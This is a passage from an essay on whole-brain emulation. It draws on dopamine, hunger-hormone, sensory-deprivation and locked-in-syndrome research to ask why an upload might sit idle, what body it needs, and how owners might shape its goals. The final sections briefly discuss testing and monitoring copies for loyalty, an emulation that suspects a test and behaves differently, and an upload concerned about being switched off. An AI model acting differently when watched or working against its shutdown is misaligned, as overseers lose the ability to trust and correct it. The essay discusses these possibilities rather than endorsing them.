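Researchers can study dopamine more precisely in mice. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (Zhou and Palmiter, 1995) describes mice that lacked only dopamine. Zhou and Palmiter disabled a gene that cells need to make dopamine, then restored it in the cells that use it to make noradrenaline. The mice seemed healthy at birth, but within a few weeks they became inactive and stopped feeding. Without treatment, such mice starve to death even with tasty food in the cage. Minutes after an injection of L-DOPA, they became more active and ate more than normal mice.

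The mice still had their dopamine neurons, with normal-looking connections to the striatum, and most features of the striatal cells receiving those connections looked normal too. A wiring diagram of one of these mice would therefore probably look much like that of a mouse that feeds itself. An emulation built from the diagram alone could not show whether the original animal fed itself or starved.

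In *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice*, Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) found that L-DOPA restores dopamine throughout the brain and that each dose keeps dopamine-deficient mice active for six to nine hours. To learn where dopamine matters for feeding, Szczypka, Kwok and colleagues (2001) used gene therapy to restore it in particular regions. They found that restoring it in the caudate putamen, the upper part of the striatum, was enough to make the mice feed (*Dopamine Production in the Caudate Putamen Restores Feeding in Dopamine-Deficient Mice*). According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, L-DOPA treatment that brings striatal dopamine to only a tenth of the usual level is enough for normal feeding.

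Activity alone doesn't make these mice pursue food. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave some of them caffeine, which makes them move about and eat without restoring dopamine. The caffeinated mice never came to prefer a lever that delivered a food pellet over one that didn't, and they were slow to collect the pellets they earned. Mice with dopamine restored mainly in the upper striatum learned to choose the lever that delivered food, and they worked as hard as normal mice when a reward required many presses.

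Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017), however, found in *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* that the mice still became active when the lights went out a day after their last L-DOPA, when the dopamine outside the cells of the striatum was below 2 per cent of normal. Even after three days without the drug, they started eating about as often as normal mice and spent about as long at it. But they ate less in total, and they lost more than a gram of body weight after missing one day's injection.

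So removing dopamine doesn't simply turn off unprompted behaviour. Fujita and colleagues gave the mice a soft gel because the animals have difficulty eating hard pellets, which suggests that clumsiness contributes to the starvation. The mice had also lived with very little dopamine since birth, except after injections, and other systems may have partly compensated. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors stopped normal mice from eating but had no significant effect on eating in the dopamine-deficient mice. An emulation that suddenly lost its dopamine might behave more like the normal mice given the drug.

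### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking," the pleasure of having something, from "wanting," the pull that makes an animal go and get it. On his account, a mouse without dopamine ignores food because it lacks the wanting, though it can still like the food. He measures liking from facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still reacted normally to sweetness. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* notes that mice without dopamine also strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, although they start drinking it less often than normal mice do.

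Berridge and Robinson call wanting "incentive salience". In their theory, an animal can know that a light means food and still treat the light as "mere information". Dopamine turns that information into something that attracts the animal and holds its attention. Critics of uploading also talk about mere information, but Berridge and Robinson are describing information already inside a living brain.

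A rival theory holds that dopamine mainly supports learning. Dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in bursts when juice arrives unexpectedly, and after training they fire at the cue that predicts the juice instead. On this view, a mouse without dopamine fails because it can't learn which actions bring rewards. The results from the caffeinated mice fit either theory, since the mice might not have learned which lever to press or might have lacked the motivation to press it. Other experiments favour the theory that dopamine drives wanting, because mice without dopamine can learn where food is in a maze. Dopamine may well support both learning and wanting.

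KD's treatment also suggests that learning isn't the only factor. In one test he watched a light turn from red to amber to green and earned money for moving his eyes quickly after green. People need about a fifth of a second to prepare an eye movement, so to earn well he had to start preparing before the green light and risk a small fine for moving too soon. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42 per cent of trials, while KD usually waited for the green light and moved early on only 8 per cent. An hour after a single dose of L-DOPA he began to anticipate the green light, and by the end of the session 43 per cent of his movements were early.

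Adam and colleagues also gave KD a test without fines, so avoiding a fine couldn't explain the results. A target appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid. Healthy volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look at the paying side and 219 to look at the other. KD took 235 and 236, so he reacted at a fairly normal speed but didn't hurry for money. After his first dose of L-DOPA, his times were 211 and 238. The difference disappeared during four weeks without medication, which suggests that the drug hadn't only helped him learn. Later, on ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, he talked more freely, took more interest in people and found a job.

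KD is a single patient, and LD took L-DOPA for the same kind of inertia without any visible benefit. But money also loses its effect in other patients with auto-activation deficit. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared how hard such patients squeezed a handle when following instructions and when squeezing for cash. Their lesions had broken the link between the money on offer and how hard they squeezed.

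### How long to wait before acting

Niv, Daw, Joel and Dayan (2007), in *Tonic dopamine*, give a mathematical account of how fast an animal should act. Their imaginary rat has to decide when to press a lever as well as whether to press it. In a simplified version of their model, acting after a delay t costs

C/t + R·t

C is the effort cost. The model divides it by t because hurrying takes more effort. R is the average reward rate, or how much the rat usually earns per second, so R·t is what it gives up by spending t seconds on this one action. A longer delay reduces the first cost and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/t² + R, equals zero, so the best delay is

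t = √(C/R)

With C = 4, the costs work out like this:

| Average reward rate R | Cost of acting after 2 seconds | Cost of acting after 20 seconds | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20.2 | 2 seconds |
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.4 | 20 seconds |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | none, because waiting longer is always cheaper |

As R approaches zero, the best delay grows without limit. A rat in this position could be able to press the lever and know what pressing it does, yet still never press it. The model also explains why hungry rats hurry even when doing things that don't bring food. R applies to all time, however the rat spends it, so when R rises, any delay loses the rat more reward.

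Niv and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine in the striatum represents R, the average reward rate. The evidence is mixed. Hamid and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, while rats worked for rewards, and found that it rose and fell with the reward rate from minute to minute. Mohebi and colleagues (2019) found the same relationship in only some of the areas that receive dopamine. The firing of dopamine cells didn't follow the reward rate, so something near where dopamine is released may control its level. If so, a model that calculates dopamine only from the firing of dopamine cells would get the level wrong.

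Zénon, Devesse and Olivier (2016) tested in people whether dopamine stands for R, and found evidence against it. L-DOPA made healthy volunteers squeeze harder when more force earned more money, but not when it saved them time, where a higher R should have mattered. They concluded that dopamine changes how much effort a reward seems to be worth. There is therefore good support for the claim that dopamine affects how readily animals and people act, but it is doubtful that dopamine stands for R in particular.

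For an emulation the difference may not matter much, because the best delay depends only on the ratio of C to R. Making the effort penalty, C, a hundred times larger has the same effect as making the average reward, R, a hundred times smaller. Either error would turn a two-second pause into a twenty-second one.

The formula only partly fits the patients. It explains how someone can put off an action indefinitely while still being able to do it. But a low R should delay answers to questions as much as any other action, and the professor answered when someone spoke to him. Perhaps a question temporarily increases the penalty for delay, since it is awkward to keep someone waiting. Or requests may reach the movement loop by a route that doesn't depend on expected reward, but the model doesn't establish which explanation is right.

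### An upload that only answers

Suppose modellers copied a woman's cortex accurately but got her dopamine system wrong, which could easily happen because an ordinary scan misses most of the relevant chemistry. The upload might answer questions with her memories and sense of humour, then sit in silence until the next one. If asked about the silence, it might say it had been thinking of nothing. Such an upload would fit the objection that an uploaded mind would do nothing until someone told it what to do.

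The objection would still be wrong about the cause. The upload would lack a working part of the woman's own brain. Orders wouldn't replace that part, just as encouragement didn't give the salesman a reason to stay out of bed, though it did get him dressed. Repairing the upload would mean correcting the chemistry.

Testers who relied on interviews could miss the fault, because conversation supplies the prompts the upload needs. They would do better to leave the upload alone for an afternoon with things the woman enjoyed and see whether it touched any of them.

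This argument uses damaged brains to predict how a faulty model would behave, and the comparison is loose. The professor and KD had lost tissue, and a scan suggested that KD's supply of dopamine to the striatum was intact. The mice had the tissue but no dopamine, and mice can't be used to test whether conversation would survive without it. No patient or animal described here had an undamaged brain with slightly wrong neuromodulation, so the idle upload that can still hold a conversation is a guess based on both kinds of case.

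Even an accurate cortex might not work normally in such an upload. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients with damage to the basal ganglia and found that the prefrontal cortex was less active than the rest of the brain. The retired policeman, by contrast, had no significant change in blood flow to his cortex. If the upload's cortex became underactive, as in those seven patients, the upload might give poor answers as well as rarely responding.

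Too much simulated dopamine could also make an upload restless or compulsive rather than inert, as some of Sacks's patients became frantic on L-DOPA. The timing of the dopamine matters as well as the amount. Sotak and colleagues (2005), in *Dysregulation of dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum inhibits feeding*, report that apomorphine, a drug that directly activates dopamine receptors, doesn't make dopamine-deficient mice eat enough. L-DOPA does, because their neurons convert it to dopamine and release it in a regulated way. Adding a constant amount of simulated dopamine therefore might not cure an idle upload. Ropinirole also activates receptors directly, and it helped KD, but his own dopamine neurons were probably still providing the timing.

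Modellers could restart an inactive emulation from the same state, change the dopamine in one region, and see whether the emulation began to act. If it did, they would have much better evidence about the cause of its inactivity than neurologists can get from any stroke patient.

Even an upload with perfectly simulated brain chemistry might sit still. In a blank simulated room where it never got hungry and nobody visited, it would gain almost nothing by acting sooner, and R would be close to zero.

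## What body and surroundings would it need?

Many of an animal's reasons to act begin in its body. For example, an animal looks for food when its energy stores are low, which its brain detects through hormonal and nerve signals. A brain scan includes the circuits that respond to these signals but not the stomach, fat and blood that produce them. The makers of an emulation therefore have to supply substitute signals, even if they set them all to zero.

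### How a need becomes a reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical account of how bodily needs lead to action. They describe the body as a list of variables that it has to keep within limits, such as glucose and temperature. Each variable h has a set point, h*, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, is the distance of the whole list from its set points:

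D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the list, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the variables by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single variable, and with n and m both equal to 1, the drive is the gap between the variable and its set point. Suppose an animal's energy is at 80 and the set point is 100, so the drive is 20. A meal worth 15 raises energy to 95 and lowers the drive to 5, for a reward of 15. A second meal of the same size raises energy to 110, which is 10 above the set point. The drive rises from 5 to 10 and the reward is −5, so the reward alone, without any instruction about when to eat, favors stopping after the first meal.

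Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing this reward also keeps an animal's body as close as possible to its set points, provided the animal values early rewards more than late ones. Without that preference, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 20 to 0 earns 20. One that lets its drive climb from 20 to 90, close to starvation, before returning to 0 earns −70 + 90, which is also 20. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the safe route still earns 20, but the dangerous one earns only −70 + 81 = 11.

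### A sensor stuck at zero

If the makers of an emulation leave out the energy signal, the brain always reads zero, and the drive stays at 100 after a meal of any size.

If Keramati and Gutkin are right, this emulation would keep finding food rewarding even though eating never brings any relief. They propose that because digestion is slow, the brain estimates from the taste what a meal will do, and calculates the reward from that estimate. With the reading at zero, a meal that tastes like 15 units should lower the drive from 100 to 85, which makes the reward 15. The reading stays at zero afterwards, so every later meal is worth 15 too.

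An older experiment on thirsty animals supports this idea. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight into the stomach through a tube. But when they stopped pecking depended only on the total amount of water they had received by either route. The feel of water in the mouth made pecking rewarding, and the body's water level determined when it stopped.

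To match animal behavior, Keramati and Gutkin make the exponent n larger than m, and both larger than 1. A strong need then makes whatever relieves it more rewarding and everything else less so. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, a drink that narrows a thirst gap from 20 to 5 has a reward value of 375 for an animal with no other needs. If the energy reading is stuck at zero, the same drink has a value of about 8. The numbers depend on the exponents, but one missing signal could clearly leave an upload with little interest in anything except food.

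### People born without leptin

Leptin is a hormone that fat cells release into the blood, and people with more fat normally have more of it. A few people have a genetic fault that leaves them with none. According to *An unexpected role for the brain in the pathogenesis of diabetic ketoacidosis*, the brain treats a low leptin level as evidence of depleted fuel stores, regardless of how much fuel the body has stored. People without leptin therefore closely resemble the emulation with the stuck sensor.

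*Effects of Recombinant Leptin Therapy in a Child with Congenital Leptin Deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and colleagues, 1999) describes a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94.4 kg. She was constantly hungry and became disruptive when anyone refused her food. She ate 1,600 kcal of a 1,670 kcal test meal and soon asked for more. Her doctors then started daily leptin injections, at a dose meant to bring her leptin to only a tenth of the level they would expect in a child of her build. Within a week she was eating about as much as her siblings and had stopped looking for food in secret. At the next test meal she ate 930 kcal, and over a year she lost 16.4 kg.

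Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues later pointed out in *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction* that this test meal was too small to show how much she would have eaten. They switched to a 4,400 kcal meal and reported that three children, including the same girl, ate 45 to 84 per cent less after two months of leptin. There was no control group, but the treatment sometimes stopped working, which allowed a comparison. Each time, the child's hunger returned two to four weeks before the weight did, and a higher dose reduced the hunger again. At least one of these episodes coincided with antibodies that blocked leptin.

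The brain can still respond to leptin after decades without it. In *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, Yupanqui-Lozno, Huertas-Quintero and colleagues (2025) treated two sisters aged 27 and 24. In a year, the older sister's weight fell from 133 to 85 kg and the younger's from 131 to 105 kg. If an upload started without a hunger signal, adding it later might therefore be enough to correct its appetite.

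Leptin also affects how the brain responds to the sight of food. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* describes brain scans of two people with leptin deficiency. Before treatment, part of the striatum, where dopamine affects motivation, was more active when they saw pictures of food they liked more, even if they had just eaten. After treatment, this happened only when they had been fasting.

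A wrong signal can have the same effect as a missing one. Funcke, Moepps and colleagues (2023) found two children who were intensely hungry although their blood contained plenty of leptin. Their leptin attached to its receptor but hardly activated it. A doctor who measured only the hormone's level would have missed the problem. The makers of an emulation could make the same mistake by setting a simulated hormone to a normal level without checking that the simulated neurons respond to it.

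### What could replace the body's signals

Missing input therefore affects the brain, and the effect depends on which signal is missing. Without leptin, the brain acts as if the body were starving, while a lack of ghrelin, a stomach hormone that increases hunger, would tend to do the opposite. Inactivity in the nerves that carry pain normally means that nothing hurts. An upload whose bodily signals were all zero would receive a contradictory combination that no living body produces.

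A simple alternative is to copy the bodily values of a healthy person who has just eaten and slept, and hold them constant. This would avoid false starvation, but in Keramati and Gutkin's model every variable would be at its set point, so the drive would be zero and neither food nor rest could be rewarding. The upload might still act out of curiosity, affection or habit, which the model doesn't cover, but it would lack the bodily changes that prompt a person to get up several times a day.

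Constant values could also conflict with what the brain has learned about its old body. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to counteract it as soon as the cue appeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. An upload would have a lifetime of such learned corrections, and they might overshoot in a body that reacted differently.

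A simulated body that changes is the better choice. It may not need detailed organs, since a few equations in which energy falls over time and rises with eating would bring back some form of hunger and relief. The upload would also need food in its surroundings and some way to reach it.

### The Eon fly

The best-known attempt to connect a brain model to a body and a world is the virtual fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues that stays silent without input, and the body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. They work together in a loop:

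1. Events in the virtual world set the activity of chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as turning or walking faster.
4. The body carries out the commands, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

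Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Eon Systems acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours. A real fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so it would complete three wingbeats between exchanges.

Most of the outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than a thousand of them, and the model reads only a handful. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each sensation excites the sensory neurons and how far a given firing rate turns the body. Controllers trained to imitate recorded fly behaviour then compute the leg movements.

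| Behaviour | What the wiring contributes | What the modellers added |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the antennae | the path from touch neurons to the descending neurons for grooming | the dust, the conversion of dust into firing, and the leg movements |
| Feeding | the path from sugar neurons to the motor neuron MN9 | the conversion of MN9's firing into a feeding movement |
| Steering towards food | the activity of DNa01 and DNa02 | how far that activity turns the body |
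| Walking | a speed signal from oDN1 | the steps themselves |
| Seeing | a path from the visual neurons into the rest of the brain | a separate vision model, which so far has little effect on behaviour |
| Escape | a path from neurons that detect approaching objects to escape neurons | nothing yet, so the body doesn't flee |

The wiring helps determine which behaviour occurs and when, while the added parts determine what it looks like. Most of what a viewer sees in the video comes from the added parts. Eon Systems compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting movement, but a convincing walk is very little evidence of the brain model's quality.

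The company's account doesn't report a run with shuffled connections, the test that Shiu and colleagues used on the brain model alone. Outsiders couldn't easily run that test on the version with a body at first, because the code that joins the brain to the body was still unreleased when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems says that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing from its virtual fly. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry, full or about to lay eggs. The virtual fly has no energy level to restore, so a large meal gives it no reason to ignore the next drop. Eon Systems describes its foraging as goal-directed, and the fly does correct its course towards food, but it does not need the food. The company also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can recover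 all of a fly's behaviour.

Eon Systems lists the nerve cord as a useful addition. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* describes another 2026 model that already includes it.

### A map that includes the body's connections

A brain cut off at the neck may lose its links to internal organs as well as to limbs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a female fly as one connected system. It identifies neurons that move the legs, wings and gut, others that sense oxygen in the abdomen, and hormone-releasing cells. About 1,800 neurons run from the cord to the brain, compared with about 1,300 in the other direction.

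Bates and colleagues estimated how much one neuron affects another by simulating signals spreading through the whole network. They found that sensory neurons in a body part usually have the strongest influence on the neurons controlling that part. The throat's muscles, for example, respond mainly to sensors in the throat. Longer connections link these local loops to produce behaviours such as walking or escape. The brain regions for learning and navigation influence the loops only weakly. Bates and colleagues conclude that these regions supervise action but aren't essential for it, which fits the observation that headless flies can walk.

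Rachel Wilson, one of the senior researchers, compares earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. She finds it mysterious that the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections. The simulation may underestimate these connections, because it assumes that signals simply add up and because the team has so far identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, warns that anatomy doesn't always predict what a circuit does.

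Wilson leaves open whether humans are built in a similar way. If they are, an upload made only from the brain would lack the circuits that most directly produce movement. Engineers could probably give every upload the same standard spinal cord, much as Eon Systems used ready-made walking controllers. People with severe spinal injuries remain recognisably themselves, which suggests that the cord holds little of what distinguishes one person from another.

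### How much a person can do without

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University studied what happens to people when very little around them changes. They paid students to lie on a bed in a small lit room for as long as they could bear it (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954, *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment*). The students wore visors that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that kept them from feeling objects. A steady hum covered other sounds. At first the students mostly slept. Later they became restless and found it hard to concentrate, and many began to see images, from simple patterns to whole scenes. Most gave up within a few days, despite the good pay.

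The students' brains stayed active even without anything to respond to. If an upload reacted as they did, a blank room would make it agitated and perhaps prone to hallucinations, rather than leaving it idle until someone gave it instructions.

Later researchers found that expectation explained part of the effect. In *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects* (1964), Orne and Scheibe put two groups of volunteers in the same ordinary room, without depriving either of stimulation. One group first signed an alarming release form and received a "panic button", while the other was told it was only a comparison group. The first group reported far more sensory deprivation symptoms. The psychologist Peter Suedfeld and others later used quiet, dark surroundings to help people relax, and many enjoyed them. So how an upload fared in a blank room might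 depend heavily on what it believed about its situation and on whether it could leave.

None of these volunteers lost contact with their bodies. They still breathed, got hungry and felt the bed beneath them.

People with locked-in syndrome have lost much more of their ability to act. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, paralyses the limbs and face but leaves the person conscious. Most communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could still pursue a goal with hardly any movement. He dictated a whole book by blinking when an assistant reached the right letter of the alphabet.

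Many people with locked-in syndrome also report a good life. In a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues, most of those who rated their well-being said they were happy. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* followed 67 patients from 2007. Six years later 39 replied, and 21 of them, or 70 per cent of those with comparable answers, rated their quality of life as high as before or higher. That figure is probably too favourable, because it leaves out people who had died or were too unhappy to reply.

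In the same study, patients who communicated with a yes-no code in 2013 reported a lower quality of life than those who didn't. The patients who used the code may simply have been more disabled. But a yes-no code also limits people to answering questions, so they can't raise a subject themselves. An upload that could speak only when someone opened a chat window would have a similar problem.

Onlookers can easily fail to notice that someone who can't move is conscious. According to *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, a relative recognises locked-in syndrome in 55 per cent of cases, and the treating physician in only 23 per cent. So anyone judging whether an upload was inert would have to rule out a fault in its connection to its body.

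These patients show that a person can remain an agent with very little movement. They are poor evidence that a person could remain one without a body, because they keep their sense of touch, and their hearts, guts and hormones still send signals to the brain. No human has ever lived without such signals, so nobody knows how a mind would respond to losing all of them.

### Whether an agent has to keep itself alive

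Some theorists think that signals from a simulated body would not be enough, because real agents have something at stake. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. An agent must maintain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms, which come from what it needs to keep going. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies because it will fall apart without food. A thermostat doesn't, because a cold room does it no harm and the temperature matters only to the people in the house.

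Man and Damasio (2019) apply a similar idea to engineering in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*. They propose robots that must monitor and protect their own soft, vulnerable bodies, so that events can be good or bad for the robots themselves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that brains exist first of all to keep bodies alive, and that emotions are perceptions of how well this is going. He doubts that a computer could be conscious just by running the right program. His argument is mainly about experience, so someone could accept it and still expect an upload to act.

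Engineers can simulate needs too. Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point, with no initial information about which actions would help. Over 1,500 steps, their average moved to the set point, and no agent was ever more than 61 units from it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same principle to artificial agents whose actions affect a simulated body. An upload with a simulated metabolism would get hungry, look for food and feel, or at least register, relief, for much the same reasons as the original person did.

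Defenders of the self-maintenance view can answer that simulated starvation doesn't threaten the program, because the computer keeps running when the energy variable reaches zero. The upload is kept in existence by electricity that someone else pays for, not by the food it finds. Hunger matters in the simulation only because a programmer wrote a rule that makes it matter, as with the thermostat.

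Engineers could remove this difference by making the danger real, for example by deleting an upload that ran out of simulated energy or making it earn the money for its servers. The upload would then continue to exist only if it acted well enough. A strict defender would still object that a bacterium builds and repairs its own material, while an upload doesn't build its processors. This objection is consistent, but it makes agency depend on who makes the parts. A robot would count as an agent if it manufactured its own chips, but not if it ran the same program on chips it bought.

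The view also doesn't easily explain goals that don't serve survival. Someone on hunger strike lets their body waste away for a political aim, and few people would call them less of an agent for it. A defender could answer that convictions and habits also maintain themselves, because acting on them strengthens them. But a faithful upload would have the same convictions and habits, and its plasticity would strengthen them in the same way, so by this answer the upload would count as an agent too.

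The strongest part of the self-maintenance view is its warning about needs that outsiders control. An operator could hold an upload's energy at 100 with one line of code so that it was never hungry again, but nobody can remove a bacterium's need for energy that way.

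## Whose goals would it have, and how could it be given others?

A faithful emulation would start out wanting whatever the original person wanted. Suppose engineers upload a nurse who loved her two children, sang in a choir, disliked her manager and meant to learn Portuguese. All of this depended on the state and parameters of her brain, so a model that copied both would have the same affections, grudges and plans without a programmer writing them in.

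In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) bases a long forecast on this assumption. He imagines an economy run by emulations, or "ems", each with the mental habits and style of one human. He expects that when ems arrive, people will still understand brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks.

The upload might have some goals the engineers don't want. If the nurse had been planning to leave nursing, the upload would be planning to leave too. Nobody has yet copied an animal's wants into a computer, so the claim that an upload would inherit the person's goals by default rests on the general argument for brain emulation.

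### Goals that copying would upset

Some of the nurse's goals would no longer fit the upload's circumstances.

| Inherited goal | What copying changes | What the upload might do |
|---|---|---|
| Eating well | hunger now depends on signals that the modellers supply | eat simulated food, miss real food, or lose interest |
| Avoiding injury | a fall can't break a bone, but someone can delete a file | worry about backups and about who controls the computer |
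| Keeping her job | the hospital may have replaced her, and the upload has no hands | apply for other work, or mourn the old job |
| Being with her children | they may have lost her, or may already have another version of her | try to join them, help from a distance, or grieve |
| Learning Portuguese | almost nothing | start the course |

Goals that refer to the person who has them cause the most trouble. Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that copying a selfish man produces a second selfish man, but each cares about himself, so their goals differ. The nurse's wish that her children be happy is easier for her copies to share, since the children's happiness would satisfy every copy. Her wish to put the children to bed herself is harder to share, because only one copy can do it on any given night.

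Current scanning methods require a dead brain, so the first upload would come to a bereaved family, which might or might not accept it. A later upload would come to a family that already had a mother, either the first upload or, if some future method left her alive, the nurse herself. The later upload would still remember giving birth to the children, and copying would not weaken its attachment to them. It might ask for a share of their time, as divorced parents do.

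The upload might also keep acting on goals that no longer matter to it. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put some of them off sugar by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Of these, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing as if they still liked sugar. An upload without hunger might similarly go to the kitchen at lunchtime out of habit. The evidence from people is less clear, since de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce such habits through long practice and failed each time.

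An upload might stop caring about anything if too many of its goals became pointless. Koene (2011) argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that a thinking being without a fixed purpose rooted in its drives can become nihilistic. He presents this as a deduction, and it may be too pessimistic about uploads. Many people who lose a spouse or a career eventually find other things to live for, and an upload would inherit whatever lets them do so.

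### Asking, paying and persuading

The simplest way to give the upload a new goal is to ask, which requires no knowledge of its neurons. If someone asks it to check a list of prescriptions, it understands the request, can recognize a dangerous dose, and can agree or refuse.

Payment also works through wants the upload already has. It might want processor time, a promise that nobody will switch it off, or money for the nurse's children. Hanson expects competition to push most ems' wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of their hardware and its upkeep. At that level an em works largely to keep running, so the offer of pay starts to resemble a threat.

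The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why owners would only pay ems when they could also threaten them with pain or hunger. Hanson had argued that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard because they feared execution. Caplan's argument is stronger, since Hanson's evidence comes from people who can leave. Hanson also argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves, but some owners might have motives other than profit.

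Payment and threats change what an upload does without necessarily changing what it cares about, but persuasion can change both. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to talk to voters in Miami. Some of the 501 voters had a single conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser encouraged them to recall being judged for being different. The others talked about recycling. The first group became more positive about transgender people, and the difference was still there three months later. This was a change in attitude, which is much less than a new aim in life.

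Persuading an upload could be much more intrusive than persuading a person, because the persuader can reset it and try again. Suppose each argument has a 1 per cent chance of winning the upload over, and the persuader reloads the same saved state after every failure. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The upload would remember only the last conversation, in which it heard an unusually good argument and changed its mind.

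### Choosing whom to copy, and when

Anyone who can't easily change a mind can choose a different one instead. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects the whole em economy to descend from a few hundred to perhaps a thousand people, most picked for productivity. Hanson thinks they would tend to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. He also expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious more often than people are now, because he thinks such people are more productive.

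Caplan draws a different conclusion from the same reasoning. He thinks employers who can copy anyone will copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble people with little personal life who serve without complaint. Most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would then be wrong. An economy of uploads chosen for docility might even make it seem that uploads have no aims of their own, when employers had simply copied people who like to follow orders.

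Employers could choose which of a person's mental states to copy, as well as which person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that people's productivity varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An owner could save an emulation regularly, find its best state, and start a fresh copy from that state for every short task. A copy of the nurse as she was on her first morning back from holiday might accept work she would have refused on a Friday night.

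Shulman applies the same method to loyalty. All copies of a saved state begin with the same motives, so testers can put some of them through psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor the copies' software as they make decisions. If the tested copies prove trustworthy, the owner can make any number of others from the same file. When a job needs longer preparation, Hanson suggests training one em for it and copying that em a million times.

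Selection can't produce a motive that nobody has. If no one alive would enjoy checking prescriptions for a century without a break, searching through people and moments won't find someone who would. Testing has limits too. Bostrom warns that an emulation becomes less predictable the further its mind moves from the state that the testers checked, and that a clever one may suspect a test and behave accordingly.

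### Training by reward

Owners could also reward the upload directly whenever it does what they want, by adding input to the neurons that respond to reward. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) showed how strongly such stimulation can drive behavior. Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in fifteen rats and put each in a box with a lever that switched on a brief current. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. It almost stopped pressing when they disconnected the current.

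The stimulation can override other goals. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a short period each day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating, chose the stimulation so often that they starved.

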